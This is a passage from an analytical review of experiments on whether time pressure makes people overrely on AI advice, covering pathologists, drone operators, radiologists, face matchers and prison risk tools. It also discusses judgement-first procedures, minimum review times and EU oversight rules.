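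There is little evidence about age. Mei and colleagues cite a survey in which older people were less willing to accept ChatGPT, but it measured attitudes, not decisions. In the experiment with 235 auditors, neither age nor experience was significantly related to reliance, but most of those auditors were probably in their thirties, so the experiment provides little information about people of 20 or 70.

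An age difference could also arise from the time limit itself. If a 65-year-old usually needs 30 seconds for a task and a 25-year-old needs 20, a 20-second limit will hurry only the older person. To test whether age changes how people respond to pressure, an experimenter should give everyone the same share of their usual time rather than the same number of seconds.

### Experts with and without enough time

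Experts tend to reject advice more than other people do, according to earlier research that Liang and colleagues review. This can be sensible when the expert knows more than the aid, but overconfident experts also reject advice that would have helped them.

A deadline could affect trainees or experts more, depending on how it is set. If both have the same time limit, it should raise compliance more among trainees, who work more slowly. But if each person gets half the time they need, experts may lose more accuracy, because much of their advantage comes from details they would no longer have time to examine.

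The auditor experiment shows that professionals can become much more compliant when hurried, but it had no novices for comparison. The auditors had an average of only five years' experience, and 203 of the 235 were seniors, a rank below manager. Abdallah and colleagues compared auditors with less than 3 years' experience to more experienced auditors, including some with 10 years or more, and found no significant difference in reported reliance (p = 0.968). However, they did not vary time pressure. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* worked both with and without time pressure, but there were few of them.

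Research lacks an experiment that gives experts and novices the same cases and the same aid, and cuts each person's usual time by the same percentage. Some cases would need to contain mistakes by the aid that experts can catch when they aren't rushed. Otherwise the experts would have no advantage to lose under a deadline.

The table separates evidence that a factor affects compliance in general from evidence that it changes the effect of time pressure. The expected directions apply when the aid's advice is quick to follow.

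| Moderator | Expected direction | Changes compliance in general | Changes the effect of time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Time pressure raises compliance more | Good support, but the direction depends on whether the aid copes | Weak: it makes complying more useful, but had little effect on the auditors' increase |
| Higher stakes | Depends on who takes the blame | Mixed | Weak: no clear change in the auditor experiment |
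| More reliable aid | Time pressure raises compliance more | Good support | Mixed, but reliability clearly affects whether complying helps |
| Clearer explanation of the aid | Uncertain | Mixed | Weak: no sign of a change with the uncrewed vehicles |
| Tendency to pass decisions on | Time pressure raises compliance more | Moderate support, from use and self-reports | Untested in these studies |
| Low confidence in one's own answer | Time pressure raises compliance more | Good support | Unclear, since viewing time hardly changed confidence |
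| Heavier workload | Time pressure raises compliance more | Some support | Unclear, since the two are hard to separate |
| Older age | Uncertain | Weak | Untested in these studies |
| Greater expertise | Time pressure raises compliance less under the same limit | Moderate support for lower compliance | No direct comparison of experts and novices |

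## What professionals do in medicine and the military

Most of the people in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers, and their mistakes had few or no consequences for them. A pathologist assessing a tumour or an officer ordering a strike has been trained for the decision and has far more at stake. The auditors also complied more when hurried, but their estimates didn't put lives at risk.

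### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 25 pathologists, two pathologists in training and one other pathology staff member for *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. More than half of the 28 had over 15 years' experience. The team also analysed the same people's answers in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* and *Stuck on Suggestions*, so the three papers count as one experiment.

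Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Pathologists make this estimate because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work, and one common method needs at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist wrongly puts a sample above that threshold, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

Half the images came with a ten-second countdown, both in the unaided round and in the AI-assisted round two weeks later. The researchers first calculated that people needed about seven seconds just to enter an estimate, but testers found that too short, so the researchers used the fastest tester's average time instead. When three-quarters of the countdown had passed, the image and the AI's advice blurred. Participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

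The AI was a real model. It was very accurate on about half the images and made large errors on some of the others.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without the AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Alignment with the advice | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Correct first answers abandoned for wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
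| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

Under time pressure, alignment with the AI's advice rose by a statistically significant but small amount. A pathologist who first estimated 40% and then saw the AI's estimate of 60% would settle on just under 50% with plenty of time and 51% with ten seconds.

To count the harmful changes, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of the 25% threshold. In 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%, a participant who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. In 29 cases the AI led someone to correct a mistake. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, although it reduced the average error.

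Hurrying made the harmful changes more severe, as noted earlier, but no more frequent.

### What 28 people can show

Because each person worked both with and without the countdown, 28 people are enough to give about an 80% chance of detecting a moderate average change, one a little over half the standard deviation of the individual changes. The rise in alignment was about that size, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.10.

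The experiment had too little data to detect a change in rare errors. The rough confidence interval for the change in how often people abandoned correct answers runs from −4 to 4 percentage points, so the true rate could have risen undetected from 7% to 11% under time pressure. The difference in severity is also uncertain, with a rough interval of −4 to 21 points, because it is based on 19 cases in each condition.

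The 7% figure is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the participant was already wrong, so it isn't a switch rate either. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that pathologists were largely unwilling to adopt advice that contradicted them, since they did so only 67 times. But the paper doesn't give the number of contradictions. If there were 100, participants switched two-thirds of the time, and if there were 300, less than a quarter.

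The two-week gap causes another problem. People who estimate the same image twice rarely give exactly the same figure, even without advice, and the alignment score counts a change in either direction. If a pathologist first estimates 40%, sees the AI's 60%, and then answers 30%, the score is 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25, even though the pathologist moved away from the advice.

Hurried estimates were less accurate and probably varied more, which alone could have raised the score from 0.49 to 0.55. The experiment had no group that judged the images twice without the AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the advice.

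*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* examined what happened when the AI's error resembled the pathologist's own. Participants gave the AI's figure more weight than their first estimate when the two were close, but slightly less when they were far apart. The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen this preference for advice close to the first estimate, but the preference seemed to weaken. For every 10 points between the AI's figure and the first estimate, the final answer was about 6.5 points from the AI's figure with no time limit and 5.6 points with the countdown. Perhaps hurried pathologists accepted advice with less regard to whether they agreed with it. The difference is modest, and chance variation between the two rounds could also affect it.

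In *Stuck on Suggestions*, more experienced participants relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. The sample was small, so these results are weak evidence that senior staff would resist advice when hurried.

Willingness to follow an AI also varies greatly between medical tasks. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 79% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it. Senior residents switched in 84% of such cases, junior residents in 80% and professors in 66%. By contrast, people examining videos of the oesophagus in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) disregarded correct guidance in about 16% of their decisions. Neither result concerns time pressure, but they suggest that no single experiment can represent doctors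 in general.

### Searching for an answer in three minutes

Ten seconds is an unusually short time for a medical decision. Van der Vegt and colleagues set limits of 3, 6 and 9 minutes for literature searches, which are closer to ordinary practice. They cite a review that found primary care appointments averaged less than five minutes in 18 countries that together have about half the world's population.

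Each participant searched under all three limits, in random order. Those who felt hurried gained less from searching, and students, physicians and nurses showed similar patterns. This suggests that training does not remove the effect, but there were too few physicians and nurses to rule out a difference.

Unlike a decision aid, which would have displayed an answer at once, the search engine left participants to find the answer themselves. One question was whether a patient who had a heart attack two days ago could start nicotine replacement therapy. To reach the correct answer, which was yes, participants had to find a relevant article among more than 700,000 and read enough of it to work that out.

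A hurried doctor using the search engine finds less evidence and has no recommendation to accept. With the decision aid, the doctor can still follow the advice in a second, but has less time to check it. Time pressure can therefore make a search engine less useful and a recommendation more influential.

Van der Vegt and colleagues suggest that hurried clinicians need tools that find information faster. A tool that gave a direct answer would save most of the reading, but the clinician would then have to decide within the same three minutes whether to trust it.

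### Advice during an emergency

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 surgeons, physicians and other senior staff from six health systems to decide, under a time limit, whether injured patients in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The participants had no AI support for some cases, a summary of the patient's information for others, and both a summary and a recommendation for the rest.

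They were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendation than with no support, even though the recommendations were sometimes wrong. The summary alone didn't significantly improve their decisions, but it wasn't significantly worse than the summary with a recommendation either. Neither kind of support slowed their decisions.

The experiment shows that professionals can benefit from a recommendation when time is short. Because every participant had limited time, it cannot show whether hurrying made them more compliant.

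The experiment also shows a difficulty in applying the results on advice-first and judgement-first procedures. Many participants began to decide while information about the patient was still arriving, before the recommendation appeared at the end. In a real emergency, the patient's condition keeps changing. An early recommendation may rest on too little information, and a late one may reach a doctor who has already acted. A hospital therefore has less control than an experimenter over whether the advice or the doctor's judgement comes first.

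### Drone operators with four seconds

Military decisions can be as urgent as those in an emergency room. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers (average age 26) at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone operators. In each scenario, they had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack.

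A third of the 180 scenarios clearly justified an attack, with enemies present and no risk to civilians or infrastructure. Another third clearly ruled one out. The rest were morally hard because an attack would kill enemies but was likely to harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops. In half the scenarios, participants received an AI's recommendation after looking at the details and before deciding.

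Salatino and colleagues expected participants to rely more on the AI when they had only four seconds, and this to change their decisions. But the paper reports no effect of the time limit or the AI on the number of attacks, only an effect of the type of scenario. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that justified an attack, 2% of those that ruled it out and 60% of the morally hard ones.

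This is not evidence that compliance stayed the same, because the paper doesn't report how often decisions matched the AI's advice. Suppose the AI recommends an attack in 10 of 20 hard scenarios. An operator who follows every recommendation has an attack rate of 50%. An operator who ignores the AI might have the same rate by attacking in a different set of 10 scenarios, and would match its advice only by chance.

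The easy scenarios could hardly have shown an effect, since participants nearly always made the expected choice. There were only 15 hard scenarios for each combination of time limit and AI support. The reported statistics imply that the analysis of attacks included about 28 of the 36 participants, and the paper does not explain why the others were left out.

People felt less responsible under time pressure. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 70.8 on average when they had four seconds and 73.3 when they had fifteen. AI advice had a larger effect, with average ratings of 69.1 with advice and 75.2 without it. The effect of time pressure was clearest in the morally hard scenarios.

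Salatino and colleagues think the drop in felt responsibility under time pressure supports the idea that hurried people rely too much on automation. But the drop is an average over scenarios with and without the AI, and they do not report that it was larger with the AI. People may feel less responsible for any decision they had to rush. The differences are also small, and a person can feel slightly less responsible without deciding differently.

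Part of the case for the hypothesis came from the uncrewed-vehicle experiment with limits of 25 and 12 seconds, reported in Monica Tatasciore and Shayne Loft's 2024 paper *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Hurried participants used the advice less accurately, reported a heavier workload and, according to Salatino and colleagues, caught fewer of the system's errors. The missed errors are better evidence of overreliance than the feelings of responsibility in the Belgian experiment, but they do not show whether hurried participants also rejected more correct advice.

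People can rely too much on advice even when the decision is grave. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* describes an experiment in which people made simulated decisions about whether to kill, after researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children. When an AI disagreed with their first choice, they changed their minds about two-thirds of the time, although its advice was random. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final ones about 50%. The result is about overreliance in general, not the effect of a deadline.

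### Seconds in the laboratory and hours at work

Some professional decisions are as quick as those in the laboratory. In *World of ScoreCraft* (2025), sleep technologists classified short stretches of an overnight recording one after another. They took an average of 1.9 seconds per stretch without recommendations and 2.0 seconds with them, so the advice did not speed them up.

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that a person should normally have at least five seconds to review a lethal military decision that is not time-critical. ARI bases the figure partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars, because there is little research on the military case. The Belgian experiment's limits of 4 and 15 seconds lie on either side of this minimum, but the experiment had no measure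 of compliance, so it can't show whether people review advice better with more than five seconds.

Most medical work allows more time and lets people decide how to spend it. The ten-second countdown applied to every image, but Rosbach's team points out that pathologists at work have a number of samples to get through and no countdown for each. A pathologist with 30 minutes for 60 samples, 50 of them easy, could spend 20 seconds on each easy sample and 80 seconds on each of the ten hard ones. A strict limit of 30 seconds per sample would allow the same total time but much less for the hard samples, where the AI's advice most needs checking. Experiments with countdowns may therefore overstate how much a busy day increases overreliance on AI in hard cases.

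A short experiment could also understate the effect of pressure that lasts for weeks. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, reviewed research on people who work with automated systems in fields such as disaster response and defence. They note that stress can begin before a deadline and that prolonged time pressure can exhaust a team. A doctor tired from a month of double shifts may check recommendations less than a rested volunteer who has ten seconds to decide.

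Their review also gives reasons to expect professionals to cope better than laboratory participants. Experts often develop rules of thumb that work well in uncertain situations, and colleagues can take over some work when one person has too much. But a hurried group may agree too quickly. All the experiments in this section tested people alone, so they cannot show which influence is stronger.

### Who has to explain the decision

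Participants in the pathology and drone experiments did not have to justify their answers to a patient's family or a commanding officer. At work, the effect of accountability depends partly on which choice people have to explain.

*When AI Becomes Extra Work* (2026) reports that clinicians often have to document why they departed from an AI's recommendation, and that hospital staff can face dozens of alerts in a shift. Suppose a doctor gets 30 recommendations, disagrees with 20 and needs 40 seconds to explain each disagreement. Rejecting those 20 would take more than 13 minutes of writing, while accepting them might take a click each. A doctor who is behind schedule therefore has a strong reason to accept recommendations they disagree with.

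The vaccination reminder, by contrast, was quicker to dismiss than to follow. Time pressure could therefore make the same doctor more compliant with one system and less compliant with another. A laboratory result is more likely to carry over to work if accepting and rejecting advice take about as long in the experiment as they do on the job.

Responsibility for the outcome can make professionals more or less likely to follow a recommendation. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (2026) points out that emergency nurses who use AI to decide which patients to see first remain accountable for the final decision. A nurse who fears blame for missing a serious illness may accept every recommendation to treat a patient as urgent and check every recommendation to let one wait. An overall agreement rate would not show this difference.

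### Using the same system for months

The pathologists saw the AI's advice on 20 images. A hospital pathologist might see it on thousands and learn, for example, that it fails on badly stained samples but is reliable on the rest. Time pressure might then do little harm, because the pathologist would know which few recommendations to check.

Long use could also make people less careful if complying becomes a habit, as it did for the students in the 2010 experiment. The aid may change too. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who used an algorithm, warns that if an aid starts to give more false alarms, people may change how much they rely on it, and the results of an earlier field trial may no longer apply.

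Professionals may also have a different job from the participants in most experiments. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, which used a vehicle task like that of Tatasciore and Loft, notes that experts in the field often supervise a system and step in when needed, rather than accept or reject one recommendation at a time. Doing nothing counts as compliance for a supervisor, so time pressure could increase compliance simply because the supervisor has no time to intervene.

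### Few studies of real workload

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 compare how often professionals follow an AI when they are busy and when they are not. More of the recent research in working hospitals is about whether people use or accept these systems at all.

In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (2026), health workers in rural Kenya used an AI system in caring for 550 newborns at four facilities. Ninety-two percent of users agreed that it was useful, and experts judged 75% of its recommendations correct and another 15% partly correct. These results show that staff were willing to use the system during ordinary work, but they don't show whether staff followed its recommendations more often on crowded days.

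Other recent studies give less direct evidence of how clinicians decide. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) used mock alerts and hypothetical cases to test what acute-care staff would accept, and the study of emergency nurses examined their intention to use AI. People may not know how they will behave in a crowded ward, just as doctors in the earlier survey seemed to overestimate how often they accepted alerts.

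The study of 1.3 million reminders in New York remains closer to what is needed, although its data end in 2013, the reminders were not AI advice, and it measured time pressure only indirectly. A newer version could use each doctor's records to compare busy and quiet hours. It would have to account for the possibility that patients are sicker during busy hours, which could change both the advice and the right response to it. The records would give an agreement rate but not a switch rate, unless the system asked doctors for their own opinion before showing the recommendation.

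## Whether extra time or a first unaided judgement reduces overreliance

If hurried people accept too many wrong recommendations, one remedy is to give them more time, as ARI proposes with its five-second minimum for lethal military decisions. Another is to have them commit to an answer before they see the aid's recommendation. Either remedy could reduce overreliance without improving decisions, because people who reject more of an aid's wrong recommendations may also reject more of its correct ones.

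### Holding people to 25 seconds

In the first experiment of *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi and colleagues, online 2020, journal 2022), 47 online participants predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. They saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, along with an AI's prediction. Each case lasted a fixed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and participants could not move on early.

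The researchers reversed the AI's answers in eight cases it had predicted correctly, to create errors that participants had a fair chance of noticing. Overreliance, the share of these wrong predictions that participants accepted, fell from 52% when they had 10 seconds to 33% when they had 25.

The size of this effect is uncertain, since each participant saw only two planted errors at each time limit. The 95% confidence interval is 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second, or about 2 to 27 points over the whole 15 seconds. The researchers had also encouraged overreliance by telling participants that the AI was 85% accurate, when only 58% of the predictions they then saw were right.

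Extra time seems to have done little to help participants notice the AI's own mistakes. Of the 28 predictions that the researchers did not alter, about seven were wrong, but participants disagreed with only about 10% of the 28 at every time limit. The researchers think that participants knew no more than the AI about these students. If so, participants who could not recognise an error in 10 seconds may not have recognised it in 25 either.

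### A 30-second wait for the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, delayed the advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals.

In the waiting condition, participants saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared. The researchers hoped participants would use the time to form their own opinion, as some people did with Park and colleagues' slow algorithm. In another condition, participants answered before seeing the suggestion, and in a third they had to click a button to see it.

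The paper combines the results of these three conditions and compares them with two in which the suggestion appeared at once. For the choice of which ingredient to remove, the results were:

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Wait, button or own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

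Participants in the three slower conditions resisted more bad advice, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that their accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the three-quarters of meals where the AI was right, which nearly cancelled out their 19-point gain on the quarter where it was wrong.

The combined figures don't isolate the effect of the wait. The three conditions did not differ significantly, but each participant saw only three wrong suggestions per condition, too few to reveal a modest difference. Overreliance on the complete decision, including the replacement ingredient, fell only from 30% to 26%, a statistically insignificant change.

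The three conditions seemed to help more among participants who said they enjoyed demanding thinking, but the difference between the groups was small enough that it could be due to chance. Overreliance on the first choice fell from 77% to 57% among these participants. Among the rest it fell from 50% to 37%, a change that was not statistically significant.

### When a longer review makes decisions worse

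Suppose a passport officer checks 1,000 travellers with an aid that is right 90% of the time. Alone, the officer is right 80% of the time, whether or not the aid is right about that traveller. In a brief review, the officer judges 200 travellers independently and accepts the aid's answer for the rest, while a longer review lets the officer judge 600 independently.

| Per 1,000 travellers | Brief review | Longer review |
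|---|---|---|
| Aid's errors caught, out of 100 | 16 | 48 |
| Correct recommendations overruled, out of 900 | 36 | 108 |
| Overreliance | 84% | 52% |
| Correct decisions | 880 | 840 |

The longer review cuts overreliance from 84% to 52% but results in 40 fewer correct decisions, because the officer catches 32 more of the aid's errors while overruling 72 more of its correct recommendations. If the aid were right only 70% of the time, the same change would raise the number of correct decisions from 720 to 760.

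In this example, longer review lowers accuracy whenever the aid is more accurate than the officer alone. It is still worthwhile if accepting one of the aid's errors does more than 2.25 times as much harm as overruling a correct recommendation, because it catches 32 errors and adds 72. A border agency might reasonably think that admitting an impostor is that much worse than delaying an honest traveller.

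The officer would also do better by choosing the right travellers to examine. If most of the aid's errors involved old photos, and the officer judged old photos better than the aid did, spending extra time on them could raise accuracy even though the aid was better overall.

### Giving the time to doubtful cases

In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues tried to direct people's time in this way. They recruited 479 people for the same prediction task and withheld three of the ten facts from the AI, so that participants had information that the AI lacked. The AI had low confidence in half of the 40 cases. One group had 25 seconds for each low-confidence case and 10 seconds for each of the others. Another group had the same time limits and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high.

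For comparison, one group had about 18 seconds for every case, and another had 10 or 25 seconds at random. The last group had 25 seconds per case and no AI.

| | Correct when the AI was wrong and had low confidence | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|
| 18 seconds for every case | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| 25 seconds for low-confidence cases | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 43.8% | 61.9% |
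| No AI | 61.8% | 61.9% |

Extra time for the doubtful cases made almost no difference by itself. People caught significantly more errors when they also knew that the AI was unsure, but their overall accuracy was no better than that of people without an AI. No group saw the AI's confidence without the change in timing, so the confidence label alone may have produced the improvement.

The new timing may even have damaged trust in the AI. Participants who had 10 seconds for high-confidence cases, but did not know why, agreed with the AI on 84% of those cases, compared with 88% in the group that had 18 seconds for every case. *Deciding Fast and Slow* suggests that the first group spent longer on the cases where the AI was weakest, and so came to underestimate it.

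This AI was right about 60% of the time, about as often as people working without it, so the experiment does not show how the method would work with a much more accurate aid. With such an aid, there might be few doubtful cases in which people could improve on its answer.

### Radiologists who answered first

A judgement-first procedure doesn't necessarily take longer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first and could then revise it. Median time per image was 152 seconds for the first group and 139 for the second, though individual averages ranged from about one minute to more than six.

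The radiologists who gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's agreed with it slightly less, on 89% of findings compared with 91%. Most of this agreement was that a finding was absent. When the AI flagged a finding as present, the radiologists who judged first agreed 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the others. The difference came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

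The eight radiologists changed 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses. They revised about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Participants in Hua and colleagues' study switched in nearly half of their disagreements over faces. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis takes effort. The radiologists who answered first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for the others.

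Accuracy was 90% for those who answered first, 91% for those who saw the AI's answers from the start and 94% for the AI alone. Accuracy is a poor measure of skill here, because only 7% of the findings were present and marking every finding as absent would have scored 93%.

The results are more informative for the findings on which experts were least likely to disagree. On these, radiologists who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% compared with 96%). If the AI was right on 94% of them, as it was overall, answering first would gain about 0.2 percentage points of total accuracy and lose about 1.9. With so few radiologists, both differences are uncertain, but they show how a safeguard against a good aid's errors can reduce overall accuracy.

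### The prison risk tool

In Catalonia, officials use a tool called RisCanvi to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, cite an earlier report that these officials agree with the tool 96.8% of the time, and note that only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

These two figures don't prove that officials overrely on the tool. The agreement rate covers all of the tool's ratings, not only the high ones, and officials might have given many of the same ratings without it. A second person also has to approve any change to a rating, so disagreeing takes more work than agreeing.

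Agudo and colleagues tested whether the order of judgement and advice matters, with 150 members of the public in Spain. Participants read witness statements about three crimes and judged whether each defendant's probability of guilt was low, medium or high. A fictitious AI also gave an assessment, which in the third case contradicted the statements. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment. The other group saw the assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave its own judgement.

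| Third case, where the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| **Own judgement, without the AI on screen** | | |
| Correct | 66% | 37% |
| **Decision with the AI on screen** | | |
| Correct | 43% | 34% |
| Same as the AI's wrong assessment | 14% | 20% |
| "Medium" | 43% | 46% |

People who judged first did much better than those who did not, until they saw the AI's incorrect assessment. Their accuracy then fell from 66% to 43%, which was not significantly different from the other group's 34%. Few of them adopted the AI's answer, but many ended up choosing "medium". An agreement rate would miss this effect, because the wrong advice led people to abandon the right answer without adopting the AI's.

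In a larger experiment with 260 people and nine cases, the AI was wrong about three. Of those who judged first, 21% followed at least one wrong assessment, compared with 24% of those who saw the AI's assessment first. The share who got all three decisions right was also about the same in both groups. First judgements were more accurate than those made after wrong advice, but judging first did not make final decisions more accurate. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people decide first, the AI then point out possible mistakes, and another person or a committee resolve any disagreement.

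### Showing advice only after a disagreement

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested a similar use of AI as a second opinion. They ran three online experiments in Germany with an AI that was right about 92.5% of face pairs. They conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

The first experiment, with 80 people, partly supports this. When participants had to ask for advice, they did so on only 27% of pairs. Compared with automatic advice, they were less accurate when the AI was right and somewhat more accurate when it was wrong, though the improvement was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was about the same.

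In the last experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with the AI's advice on screen from the start. For other pairs, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They rejected 41% of the correct advice shown after a disagreement, compared with 6% of the correct advice shown from the start. They accepted 16% of the wrong advice shown after a disagreement, compared with 28% of that shown from the start.

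This looks like the same trade-off, but the percentages cover different kinds of cases. Advice that appears only after a disagreement never reaches people who already have the same answer. Over all the pairs, the trade-off runs the other way:

| Errors per 1,000 pairs | Advice from the start | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer differed from a correct AI answer | 56 | 40 |
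| Accepted wrong advice | 21 | 9 |
| Reached the AI's wrong answer alone, so saw no advice | 0 | 19 |
| **Total** | **77** | **68** |

Answering first reduced the number of correct AI answers that people ended up rejecting, from 56 to 40. But it increased the number of pairs on which both the person and the AI were wrong, from 21 to 28. An agency that worries most about impostors who get past both the officer and the system might therefore prefer to show the advice immediately. Evidence on this point is limited because each participant saw only about three wrong AI answers under each procedure.

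People who answered before seeing the AI's advice were right on 93.2% of pairs, slightly more than the AI alone. This was not significantly different from the 92.3% they got right when they saw the advice from the start.

None of these experiments on answering first put people under time pressure. The best evidence for hurried people is still the alien medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, in which participants overrelied less when they answered before seeing the recommendation.

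### What European rules say about time

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to overrely on it, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

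As published in 2024, neither article sets a minimum review time. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to do the job, but the article does not specify this. For AI that identifies people at a distance, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it does not require them to compare the faces before seeing the system's result.

These duties do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products. The 2024 list includes some systems that assess the risk of reoffending, but not systems that only check whether a person is who they claim to be. The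 passport officer's aid would therefore probably fall outside these rules.

Technical standards could be more specific about how to organise oversight. But by October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk AI, on quality management.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is already in force, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid this rule with a token human review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

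The guidelines don't specify a review time either, but considering all the data takes time. An official who has 20 seconds for a 30-page file can hardly meet that standard. Ten minutes would allow a proper review but would not prove that one took place.

### Whether to set a minimum review time

The evidence does not support a general minimum review time. Only the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues shows that enforced time alone reduced overreliance, and the researchers deliberately chose errors that participants could probably spot. In their larger experiment, giving people 25 seconds instead of 18 brought almost no benefit unless they also knew that the AI was unsure.

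A suitable minimum would also depend on the task. Rastogi and colleagues chose 10 to 25 seconds after measuring how long people needed for the task in their study. The same limits would change little for a passport officer who already spends 40 seconds on each traveller, and would be far too short for a doctor who has to read a long medical history.

People may also spend the required time waiting rather than thinking. Of the 47 participants in the first experiment, only 15 said they frequently used all the time they had.

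The case for extra time is stronger when reviewers have information the aid lacks, or when missing one of its errors would be especially harmful. Employers who set a minimum review time would also have to provide enough staff. An officer with 60 travellers to check in an hour has 60 seconds for each. With a 90-second minimum, the officer could check only 40, leaving 20 in the queue.
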